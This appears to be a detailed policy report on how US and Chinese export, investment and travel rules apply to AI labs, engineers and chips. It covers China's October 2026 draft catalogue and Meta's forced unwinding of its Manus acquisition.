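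The rule applies to technology and source code that are subject to the EAR. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough to trigger it. BIS uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese engineer who becomes a permanent resident of Britain counts as British. The rule does not cover green card holders or people with refugee protection in the United States.

A deemed export of technology to a foreign national needs a license only if sending that technology to the person's country would need one. When BIS restricted AI chips and the technology for designing them in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new license requirements, so companies can generally keep Chinese engineers on AI chip projects unless the work involves technology covered by older national security controls. BIS also exempts some releases of technology to the regular employees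 of foreign companies, for example if the employer screens them for close ties to arms-embargoed countries.

These rules affect AI labs less than chip designers. BIS never enforced its control on model weights, and nobody needs a license to discuss a published training method. A lab's unpublished code from the United States is usually subject to the EAR, but most of it is not on the Commerce Control List, so the lab would not normally need a license to show it to a Chinese colleague.

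### One London office under the four rules

Suppose an American AI lab wholly owns a British company with an office in London. An American citizen manages the office, a British engineer writes software, and a researcher whose only citizenship is Chinese works there on a British visa. The table shows how American rules apply in this case. Its last column covers work with controlled American technology, and the other columns assume the work uses nothing subject to the EAR.

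| | Working for a Chinese military-intelligence unit | Training a model for a Chinese company | Making a barred investment | Sharing controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American parent | License required if it takes part | License required if it knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Must try to stop the subsidiary | May need a license to send it to London |
| British subsidiary | Not bound | Not bound, but could join the Entity List | Bound only through its parent | May need a license to show it to the Chinese researcher |
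| American manager | License required | License required if the manager knows of such a use | May not direct the deal | Same limits as the subsidiary when showing it to others |
| British engineer | Not bound | Not bound, but could join the Entity List | Not bound | May see it once the London office may have it |
| Chinese researcher | Not bound | Not bound, but could join the Entity List | Not bound | Seeing it counts as a reexport to China |

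If a Chinese military-intelligence unit hired the office to train a model, the manager would have to refuse the work. The British engineer and the Chinese researcher could work on it without breaking section 744.6, although British law might stop them, and China has its own rules for AI staff. The parent could not give them money or advice. Section 744.6 does not require the parent to stop them, but the Treasury does require it to try to stop the same subsidiary from buying a small stake in a barred Chinese startup.

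This gap is smaller in practice than in the table, because the office probably could not do the work without American technology. If the engineer used Nvidia chips or the parent's unpublished code, the EAR's controls on items would apply to the engineer too. Even a company that makes its own products in Europe can misjudge whether the EAR applies. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two of its German subsidiaries had produced for Huawei. According to Miller & Chevalier, the plants had used equipment derived from American technology, and Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to handle the rule.

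The engineer could also resign and join a Chinese lab, and none of the four rules would apply if the engineer took only general skills and published knowledge. The American manager could take a job there too, as long as it did not involve weapons or military intelligence. But as an executive there, the manager could not direct the lab's investments in other Chinese AI companies if the Treasury's rules barred Americans from making them.

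## What does China forbid its AI firms to take abroad?

China controls what its AI companies take abroad mainly through its technology export catalogue, which lists technologies that people in China may not export or may export only with a license. The catalogue had little on AI models until October 2026, when the government proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies. The government had also tightened its rules on overseas investment that summer. These rules bind China's own companies and citizens, so they apply no matter who supplies the chips.

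### How the catalogue works

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology write the catalogue under the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on importing and exporting technology. They first published it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. Their reasons for listing a technology can include national security, the public interest and public health.

The catalogue covers know-how more than goods. A company generally needs no license under it to sell solar panels to Brazil, but may need one to teach a Brazilian manufacturer how to make them. The law defines exporting technology as transferring it from China to another country through trade, investment or "economic and technological cooperation", according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, which translates the commerce ministry's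 answers to reporters in July 2025. On its face, this definition includes a transfer from a Chinese parent company to its foreign subsidiary.

Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a license to export restricted ones. They may export any other technology without a license, but they must register the contract.

Getting a license for a restricted technology takes two steps. The company first applies to the provincial authorities, who have 30 working days to examine the technology. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, which the company needs before it can begin substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and sign a contract. It then submits the signed contract to get the license, which takes up to another 15 working days. An American exporter can usually agree on a sale first and apply to BIS afterward. Information on how Chinese officials decide is harder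 to find. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation from a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the catalogue does not describe the review.

Dual-use technologies are controlled separately, under the 2020 Export Control Law. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, describes this as the system that makes headlines, because the Chinese government has used it to restrict critical minerals during its trade disputes with the United States. The catalogue applies only when technology leaves China, but the Export Control Law also covers a Chinese citizen who gives a controlled item to a foreigner inside China, such as in a Shanghai office, much as the American deemed-export rule does.

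### The TikTok entries of 2020

In August 2020 President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, the Beijing company that owned TikTok, to take effect in 45 days. ByteDance was then negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business. Three weeks after the order, the Chinese ministries put two AI technologies on the restricted list, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. One was "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis", which fairly describes the system that chooses TikTok's videos. The other was "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology".

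Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance should consider whether it had to suspend its negotiations. His advice followed from the licensing procedure, which bars companies from serious negotiations without a letter of intent. ByteDance said it would comply, and no sale took place that year.

Under the new entry, ByteDance could still sell TikTok, but Chinese officials would decide whether the buyer could have the algorithm, without which the business was worth much less. When the US and Chinese governments agreed on a plan for TikTok in September 2025, a Chinese official spoke of licensing the algorithm's use, which would mean ByteDance still owned it.

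The interface entry was narrow. Its examples were speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice wake-up and "interactive understanding". A lawyer could argue that every chatbot uses interactive understanding, but the entry did not mention training methods or model weights.

The next two revisions did little to change this. In 2023 the ministries cut the whole catalogue from 164 entries to 134. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, described the cut as good news for internet and AI companies expanding abroad. The July 2025 revision added technologies for making battery materials. So when DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and when other Chinese labs followed, no entry clearly required them to ask permission.

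### What the October 2026 draft covers

By the summer of 2026 officials were discussing stricter rules. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that they met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was also consulting chip companies.

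On October 16, 2026 the two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 relate to AI, 12 to solar power and five to biomedicine.

The draft's first criterion for large models is their training data. According to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, companies could not export a model they had trained on China's "core data", and would need a license to export a model of any size trained on "important data" (cited in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Both terms come from China's data laws. Core data concerns national security, the economy's lifelines and major public interests. Important data is a wider class of data whose leak could directly harm security, the economy or public health. A lab that trains on trillions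 of words from many suppliers may struggle to prove that it has used neither.

The draft also has tests that do not depend on the data. It covers large-model technology that reaches any of these levels:

- 10^26 operations of training computation
- 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten

DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, is about thirty times below the first level, and its 671 billion parameters are a third of the second. To reach 10^26 operations, a lab needs a lot of hardware. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at best. If a lab gets 40 percent of that from 10,000 chips, the training takes

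10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days.

The ranking test may cover more models. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), Reuters found that the test refers to assessments of performance, use or efficiency, and that the draft does not identify which rankings count. A small model could qualify by being unusually efficient. A lab knows its model's parameter count before training, but it may not learn the model's rank until after release, and that rank changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

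The draft would similarly restrict agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Companies could not export agents built mainly for defense, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure such as power grids, and they would need a license to export other agents above a set level of performance. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The draft also lists AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

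The hardware entries include high-speed links for large computing clusters and the design of "2.5-dimensional" and "3-dimensional" AI chips. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the chip designs are on the restricted list. A 2.5D design places several chips side by side on a shared base, while a 3D design stacks them. Chinese designers are particularly interested in both because combining chips is one way to get more performance from factories that cannot buy the best equipment.

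### Using a model and receiving a copy

Under the draft, installing a restricted Chinese model on the servers of a bank in Kuala Lumpur would count as exporting technology. The controls on large models would not apply if the bank instead used the same model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), a website, an app or a software subscription. They also would not apply to lightweight versions that run on devices.

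BIS reasoned in much the same way in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing, where customers used a computer that was never shipped to them. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that China prefers to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access and operations abroad. This separation is imperfect because a customer can train a rival model on an API's answers, though the customer does not get the weights.

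A Chinese company can also run its model abroad on its own machines, which would be an export. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that overseas computing centers that Chinese firms build and operate could qualify for measures such as automatic licensing, and that similar measures could apply when a company deploys a model through its own overseas cloud. Presumably the company would still have to apply but could expect to get the license.

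The ministries have said less about foreign-owned servers. EconoTimes, again citing Reuters, reports that researchers at major Chinese labs were asking for guidance on whether the rules cover training or running models on such servers. The answer matters a great deal to the labs that rent computing power in Southeast Asia.

Publishing a model's weights makes them available worldwide at once. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports. A foreign company could therefore keep using weights it downloaded last year. The controls would have more effect on models whose developers keep the weights secret, such as one that Alibaba licenses to a foreign bank.

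### The registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax

One duty took effect the day the ministries published the draft. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register certain exports of the listed technologies on the commerce ministry's website. Yicai Global lists three kinds of export: transferring ownership to a foreign entity, licensing technology for use abroad, and giving a foreign entity ownership or actual control. The duty also covers deals that were already under way.

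On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, had completed their registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Foreigners had been using both companies' models long before that. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the registration concerns transferring or licensing the underlying technology, and that people abroad could already use DeepSeek's service.

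Registration normally means telling the government something, not getting its permission as with a license. If DeepSeek obtained its "rights" by registering, officials may be treating the form as a kind of approval, and they could delay a release by not accepting it. But the only source is an account with close links to the state, which was trying to reassure companies that business could go on. Neither lab immediately replied to Reuters.

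The draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Only the registration duty was in force, although the title of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, may suggest otherwise. The public could comment on the draft until November 15. The ministries' previous large revision took about a year, from a draft in late 2022 to the final version on December 21, 2023. According to 段 and colleagues, the ministries narrowed or clarified some proposed entries after hearing from industry. DeepSeek and its competitors may therefore spend months registering technologies under definitions that could still change.

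### Rules on investing abroad

The catalogue applies to a technology when it leaves China. Another set of rules covers a company's money and still applies after the company has opened its foreign office.

China's State Council issued the Regulation on Overseas Investment as Decree No. 837, effective July 1, 2026. China Briefing's *China’s New ODI Regulation* (2026) describes a broad definition of investment that includes loans, guarantees and acquiring control or management rights. The definition may also cover investments made through holding companies and other indirect structures. So a Chinese founder who controls a Singapore startup through a Cayman Islands company cannot assume that the arrangement is outside the rules.

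The regulation keeps the older system, in which investors file some investments with the authorities and need approval for others. It adds national security review and requires investors to keep reporting after they invest. Officials can now intervene at any stage, whereas before they concentrated on whether a company could invest.

The regulation also covers technical knowledge that employees carry abroad. Jennings (2026), in the South China Morning Post, cites the law firm Charltons' reading that Chinese investors must avoid the unauthorized use of prohibited technologies or data abroad, including through "personnel reassignments and training events". If a lab posts ten engineers from Hangzhou to Singapore and they teach local staff a restricted method for connecting computing clusters, the company may have made an unlicensed export even though it sent no files. It will be hard to distinguish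 the engineers' general experience from the restricted method, and officials will rarely be present when the engineers teach.

On October 22, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced a revised rule requiring investors to report major problems abroad more diligently, including foreign demands to hand over technology or sell their stakes. China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026) quotes a statement in which the NDRC complained that "a small number of countries and regions" had made such demands of Chinese investors. The reporting duty may have begun on a different day from the announcement.

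The duty to report a demand does not itself forbid a company to meet it. If the Malaysian government asked a Chinese-owned data center for technical details as a condition of its permit, the owner would have to tell the NDRC, which could then press the company to refuse before it had handed anything over. China also has blocking rules that can forbid companies to obey some foreign laws.

### Limits on staff travel

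Press reports and published law differ on how freely Chinese AI staff can travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travelers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would detain an executive to gain an advantage in negotiations. According to the newspaper, this was advice rather than an outright ban, but people who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterward.

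The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the lab's parent company was holding their passports. The parent company imposed that restriction, though perhaps with official encouragement. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither includes enough information to estimate how many engineers such limits affect.

China's exit law already lets government departments stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security or interests. The State Council added entry and exit regulations in Decree No. 841, published on July 22, 2026 and effective September 15. Under the heading of entry and exit bans, CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) highlights Article 4, which concerns citizens who violate export control regulations or rules on technology. An engineer who exports technology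 without permission may therefore risk a travel ban, but no published rule appears to ban AI staff as a group from traveling. The founders of Manus could not leave China because of a dispute over one deal.

### Beijing's reasons, and the objections

The commerce ministry calls the draft a routine revision that does not target any country, and also gives security reasons for it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, one aim is to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves and so threaten critical infrastructure.

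Cui Fan, who had advised ByteDance in 2020, gave Global Times a more commercial reason for updating the catalogue. Cui argued that some countries restrict Chinese research while forcing China to transfer technology, and that updates help keep the most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked".

The security argument explains the ban on exporting malicious-code technology well, but it explains the entries on chip design and cluster links less well, because a foreign company that learned to stack chips would become a competitor before it became a security threat. The word "routine" is also hard to reconcile with a registration duty that began on the day of publication and covered unfinished deals. The draft seems to reflect both a real concern about misuse and an effort to protect an industry that has recently gained valuable technology.

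Chinese labs have reason to worry about the details, though most of their complaints in the press are anonymous requests for guidance. Their main advantage abroad is that customers can download their models cheaply, adapt them and run them on their own machines, which customers of the leading closed American models cannot do. A slow licensing process would damage that advantage first. Automatic licenses would solve most of the problem if officials granted them quickly.

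Foreign partners face a different uncertainty. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade lawyer Ting Peng says the registration duty goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments, intellectual property deals and corporate transactions. A European company that buys a Chinese startup might now find that the seller cannot hand over the startup's most valuable asset. In response to the more alarmed reactions, Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, says export controls are usually not export bans. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the United States might retaliate with its own restrictions.

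### A Chinese lab that trains in Malaysia

Suppose a Beijing lab sets up a Malaysian subsidiary, rents 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator in Johor, and trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, which is large enough to meet the draft's second test. The table shows which steps would involve the Chinese authorities, assuming the lab's training methods are among the listed technologies.

| Step | While the draft is pending | If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged |
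|---|---|---|
| Set up and fund the subsidiary | Filing or approval, then continuing reports | Same |
| License the training methods to the subsidiary | Registration | License |
| Send "important data" to Johor | Security assessment by China's internet regulator | Same, and the model needs a license because of its data |
| Post engineers to Johor to train local staff | They may not pass on technology without any permission it requires | Same, but more technology needs permission |
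| Run the training on the operator's servers | Probably nothing, if the lab keeps control | Unclear |
| Download the finished weights to Beijing | No export approval | No export approval |
| Sell access to the model through an API | No approval for the access | No approval for the access |
| Install a copy on a Malaysian bank's servers | Registration | License |
| Publish the weights | Registration | License, probably automatic |

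The hardest question is whether the training run itself is an export. During the run, the lab's code and the unfinished model are on a foreign company's machines. But the operator gets no right to use them, and the registration duty covers transfers of ownership, licenses and changes of control. Renting a server is none of these, so the lab probably has nothing to register for this step. The final catalogue could be stricter, because the commerce ministry's test for the draft is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, which can happen without a change of owner.

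On the plain definition, the catalogue does not cover a method that the engineers invent in Johor, because the method did not come from China. In practice, they would probably build it on code from Beijing, and the lab would have trouble separating the two.

The operator that rents the 5,000 H100s to the lab also needs an American license, because their aggregate TPP of about 79 million is more than six times the level at which BIS requires one. The Chinese draft favors a computing center that the lab builds and runs itself by offering it an automatic license, but BIS is stricter about chips that a Chinese subsidiary owns than about chips it rents. A lab that wants easier treatment from China therefore faces stricter American rules, unless it can equip its own center with chips that BIS does not control.

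## Can an AI firm leave its home state's reach by moving?

A Chinese lab that trains its models in Malaysia is still a Chinese company. Some founders go further and move the company itself, setting up a new parent company and headquarters abroad and relocating most of the staff. Whether this frees them from their home government's control depends on which firms that government treats as its own and what it can still do to the people who left. The best-known case is Manus, an AI startup that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta. Four months after the sale, the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo it.

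### Five tests of a firm's nationality

Governments use at least five tests to decide where a firm belongs, and a firm can change its result on some much more easily than on others. Founders can incorporate a company in Singapore within days without moving anyone. Changing a firm's headquarters requires moving the people who run it. Changing its ultimate parent usually means selling control, and changing who owns its shares means finding buyers for them. No firm can change where its engineers first built its product.

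| Test | Example of its use | What a firm would have to do | Manus just before its sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | The EAR's definition of a U.S. person | Form a new company elsewhere | Singapore |
| Headquarters | BIS's controls on AI chips | Move the management | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | BIS's controls on AI chips | Sell control or move the parent | Possibly a Cayman Islands company |
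| Ownership share | BIS's Affiliates Rule | Sell shares | Chinese and American investors, in undisclosed proportions |
| Origin of the technology and team | China's decision on Manus, as lawyers interpret it | Nothing would help | China |

Under BIS's headquarters test, Manus had probably stopped being Chinese by the end of 2025. This is valuable because, as Fortune (2026) points out, AI founders who stay in China cut themselves off from American funding and chips. When the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in Manus in 2025, Senator John Cornyn accused American investors of subsidizing "our biggest adversary in AI", according to Fortune (2025). But Chinese officials can still consider a firm Chinese after it has moved and satisfied the American tests.

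### The 50 percent rule

Ownership matters most for companies connected to the Entity List. Until September 2025, BIS's restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until BIS found out and listed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS adds up the listed companies' direct and indirect stakes. If one listed company owns 35 percent of a startup in Penang and another owns 15 percent, the rule covers the startup and applies the stricter of the two owners' restrictions.

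The rule also continues down a chain of companies. If the Penang startup owns half of a company in Jakarta, the rule covers the Jakarta company as well, even though the listed companies' combined interest in it is only

50% × 50% = 25%.

Sellers have to find out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalize them for a mistake even if they acted in good faith. A seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out, find an exception or apply for a license. A large minority stake does not trigger the restrictions by itself, but BIS treats it as a warning sign that requires more checking. BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce about 170 more license applications a year. That figure excludes sales that companies would abandon.

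A subsidiary would not escape this rule by moving to another country, but it could if its parent sold shares. If a listed Chinese lab cut its stake in a Singapore company from 60 percent to 49, the automatic restrictions would end, provided no other listed company owned shares in it. BIS anticipated this problem and kept the power to list such companies individually. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

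The rule is not currently in force. Its one-year suspension was due to end in November 2026, but shortly before then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Under the older approach, which applies until then, a listed company's separate subsidiary is not subject to the Entity List restrictions unless BIS names it. An unnamed subsidiary still needs a license for advanced AI chips if its ultimate parent is in China.

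### From Beijing to Singapore and Meta

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, started an earlier software company in Wuhan around 2015. The Manus team's first company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, dates from April 2022. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. This chronology comes from an analysis published by Chambers, a legal publisher, and written from the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer. The analysis cites a Wall Street Journal report that engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of Manus and that Xiao still owned 28 percent of that company in early 2025.

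Manus is an AI agent that can research a market or write software with little supervision. Its developer released it in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed most of its Chinese operations. By December it employed 105 people, some of them in Tokyo and San Francisco.

Manus announced its sale to Meta on December 29, 2025, and said it would keep operating from Singapore. Fortune (2025) reported a claim that no Chinese ownership would remain after the sale. On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law.

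In March Chinese authorities summoned Xiao and other executives, including the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and prevented them from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report relayed in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the restriction on two executives as guidance, not a formal ban. The commerce ministry said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter.

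On April 27 the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, published a one-sentence decision that prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from it, without giving reasons. Manus says Meta had acquired it on December 29, so the companies had to undo a completed deal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) nevertheless calls the acquisition "proposed".

Meta began by cutting Manus off from its internal data systems in June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus confirmed on August 11 that it was separating from Meta, in *A Note to Our Users* (2026). It said it would delete data that some users had generated since the day of the acquisition, to comply with rules in "specific jurisdictions". Those users could back up their data first and restore it two days later.

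Much of what newspapers have reported about the money and the travel restrictions has no official confirmation.

| Subject | Confirmed by the company or a government | Reported by the press |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 funding round | $75 million, with a Benchmark partner joining the board | A valuation of about $500 million |
| Sale to Meta | Announced on December 29, 2025 | A price of $2 billion to $3 billion |
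| Executives' travel | Nothing | Prevented, or advised, not to leave China from March 2026 |
| Separation from Meta | Under way in August 2026 | A $2 billion buyback by early investors |
| October 2026 funding round | More than $500 million | A target valuation of $4 billion |

In mid-August the separation plan still needed final approval from the NDRC and other regulators, according to the Financial Times. On October 8, Manus's parent company announced the new funding round as Manus resumed independent operations.

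### Why China used investment review

Many observers expected China to use its export controls. The Financial Times reported in January 2026 that the commerce ministry was assessing whether moving Manus's staff and technology to Singapore had required an export license. At the time, Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* suggested that China might not penalize Manus, because the company seemed to have left the country completely.

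An export case would have been hard to win. The technology export catalogue's entry on AI interfaces applied only to technologies specifically designed for Chinese and China's minority languages. Even a successful case would not have returned the company to its former owners because, as O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains, export and data rules do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. China's competition authority can investigate mergers, but the law firm notes that it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons.

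The NDRC instead used a foreign investment security review, a procedure for deciding whether a foreigner's purchase in China threatens national security. Under measures that took effect in 2021, a foreign investor must notify officials before it gains control of a business in a sensitive field, including "key technologies" and important internet services. An investor with less than half the shares still counts as having control if it can strongly influence the firm's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases. Officials can also review unreported deals and order the parties to reverse an investment.

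O'Melveny describes the Manus decision as the first order under these measures to unwind a completed deal. Public prohibitions of any kind are rare. According to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026), companies often consult officials while still designing a deal, then change or drop it if the answer looks bad.

### How a sale abroad became investment in China

Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment "within China", so the NDRC needed to connect the sale to Chinese territory. The NDRC gave no reasons in its decision, so lawyers have had to infer the connection.

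The argument that China can still regulate Manus starts with the work done in Beijing before the move. Chambers treats Manus as the same business after its owners moved it into a new company in Singapore, with the same product and much of the same team. The law covers "indirect" as well as direct investment, so on this view Meta gained control of a business that was still partly Chinese when it bought the Singapore company. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, calls this principle "substance over form" and says officials probably saw the move as an attempt to escape Chinese regulation.

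Some indirect investments are easy to recognize. If an American company buys a Cayman Islands company that owns a factory in Suzhou, the buyer gains control of a Chinese business even though both parties to the sale are foreign. The Manus sale would fit this pattern if the Singapore company still controlled Beijing Butterfly Effect in December 2025. The NDRC has not said whether it did, and this cannot be determined from Xiao's 28 percent stake, which dates from before the move and belonged to Xiao personally.

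The argument is considerably weaker if the Beijing company was no longer part of the group. The review measures deal with foreigners who gain control of an enterprise in China. Engineers once wrote the software in Beijing, but that does not mean there was still an enterprise there for Meta to control.

China could answer that the move and the sale were two stages of one transaction, in which a Chinese business left the country and then passed to a foreign buyer. This would be persuasive if the founders had planned the sale when they moved. But the two events were about six months apart, and no public evidence shows that the founders had a buyer in mind when they moved. A company might move to Singapore simply to buy chips and raise money there.

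Some lawyers also find a clue in the NDRC's wording. Chambers and O'Melveny both note that the decision refers to the Manus "project" and not to a particular company, which could mean that officials were looking past the corporate structure. This is weak evidence. The English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), refers to "the Manus acquisition project", which seems to mean the deal itself. The translation in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) leaves the word out.

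A test based on origins also has no obvious time limit. If Manus had stayed in Singapore for ten years and rewritten all its software there, its connection to Beijing would be much weaker. The decision does not indicate when that connection would end, or how many Chinese engineers a startup founded in Singapore could hire before officials considered it Chinese. Chambers accepts that the boundary is blurred and presents its account as a plausible reconstruction.

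### What gave the order force

The NDRC could not send officials into Manus's office in Singapore or Meta's data centers in the United States, and courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' regulatory orders. The companies had to undo the sale themselves, and several of the people they needed to do so were within China's reach.

The most important were the founders, who were in China when the decision came and could not return to their headquarters without the Chinese government's consent. The Financial Times reported in August that the government planned to let them leave after the company had canceled the sale. This timing suggests that officials were using the travel restrictions to make the companies comply, though no official has said so.

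China also had influence over the sellers. Manus's early backers reportedly included Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG. All three do much of their business in China. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relays a report that they were all taking part in the buyback. If they had refused, Meta would have had to find another buyer or give the company away.

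Meta had its own reasons to cooperate. Its social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad, which brought Meta about $18 billion in revenue in 2024. A long dispute could have put some of that revenue at risk. The agent company Meta had agreed to buy was also worth less to it once the founders could not leave Beijing.

Without these connections, the sale would probably have survived. Suppose the founders were Singaporean citizens who stayed in Singapore, the investors had no business in China, and the buyer sold nothing to Chinese customers. The NDRC could still have prohibited the acquisition, but it could have threatened the parties with little beyond exclusion from a Chinese market they were not using.

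In the real case, the executives were working abroad when the summons came and chose to obey it. Had they stayed in Singapore, they would have kept their freedom of movement, but they might never have been able to go home. A founder with parents in Wuhan may be unwilling to accept that. Changing a company's place of incorporation can take only a few days, but it doesn't end the founders' family ties, and Chinese citizens usually still need the Chinese government to renew their passports.

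China has since written more of this power into law. The border rules of September 2026 cover breaches of technology export rules, and they also apply to citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security. These citizens can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Because the ban begins only on their return, it also gives people who have already left a reason to stay away.

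### TikTok as the mirror case

The United States has also looked beyond where a company is incorporated. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a Cayman Islands company with important operations in China. In 2017 it bought Musical.ly, a video app with many American users, and later merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, after a national security review of that purchase, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American assets and user data. ByteDance did not comply, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to bar TikTok from the American market unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025.

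TikTok's headquarters in Los Angeles and Singapore did not exempt it from the 2024 law, which depended on who controlled the app. The law counts a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20 percent of it. In January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American investors took over TikTok's American business, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the venture.

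The United States had a firmer connection to TikTok than China had to Manus. When the US government acted, TikTok had about 170 million American users, along with their data and operations in the country, while China's connection to Manus was mostly in the past. The United States could tell app stores and hosting companies on its own territory to stop serving TikTok, which would have worked even if no ByteDance executive ever visited the country. Manus had few customers in China to lose, so China's power depended far more on pressuring people.

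### What founders and investors changed afterward

Manus has moved partway back toward China. While it was separating from Meta, its founders considered turning it into a joint venture incorporated in China. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, this structure would still let it raise money in US dollars. It could also prepare the company for a Hong Kong stock market listing. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an unnamed source who expects no listing process before 2027.

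Manus's investors have changed more clearly than its location. Benchmark, an American firm, led the 2025 funding round. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the October 2026 round, joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. All five have strong ties to China. Manus plans to hire in China as well as abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026). In August it was still based in Singapore and stored its data there and in the United States.

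Manus acted under unusual pressure, and one company's choices do not establish a trend, but other Chinese AI companies face new limits too. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that China was considering requiring leading AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. Its later report described this as a decision that covered ByteDance and Moonshot, among others, and mentioned a clampdown on Chinese companies with offshore structures that wanted to list in Hong Kong. A startup with a Cayman Islands parent may therefore find it harder to raise American money and to go public.

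Lawyers have changed their advice to buyers and investors. O'Melveny suggests that parties consider approaching the NDRC before they complete a sale, even if both companies are outside China. Chambers recommends making the necessary approvals a condition of closing, so that a buyer does not pay for a company it may have to return. Zhou warns investors that they can no longer count on selling a successful Chinese-founded startup to a foreign technology company. Investors who heed this warning will probably pay less for shares in such startups, wherever the startups are headquartered.

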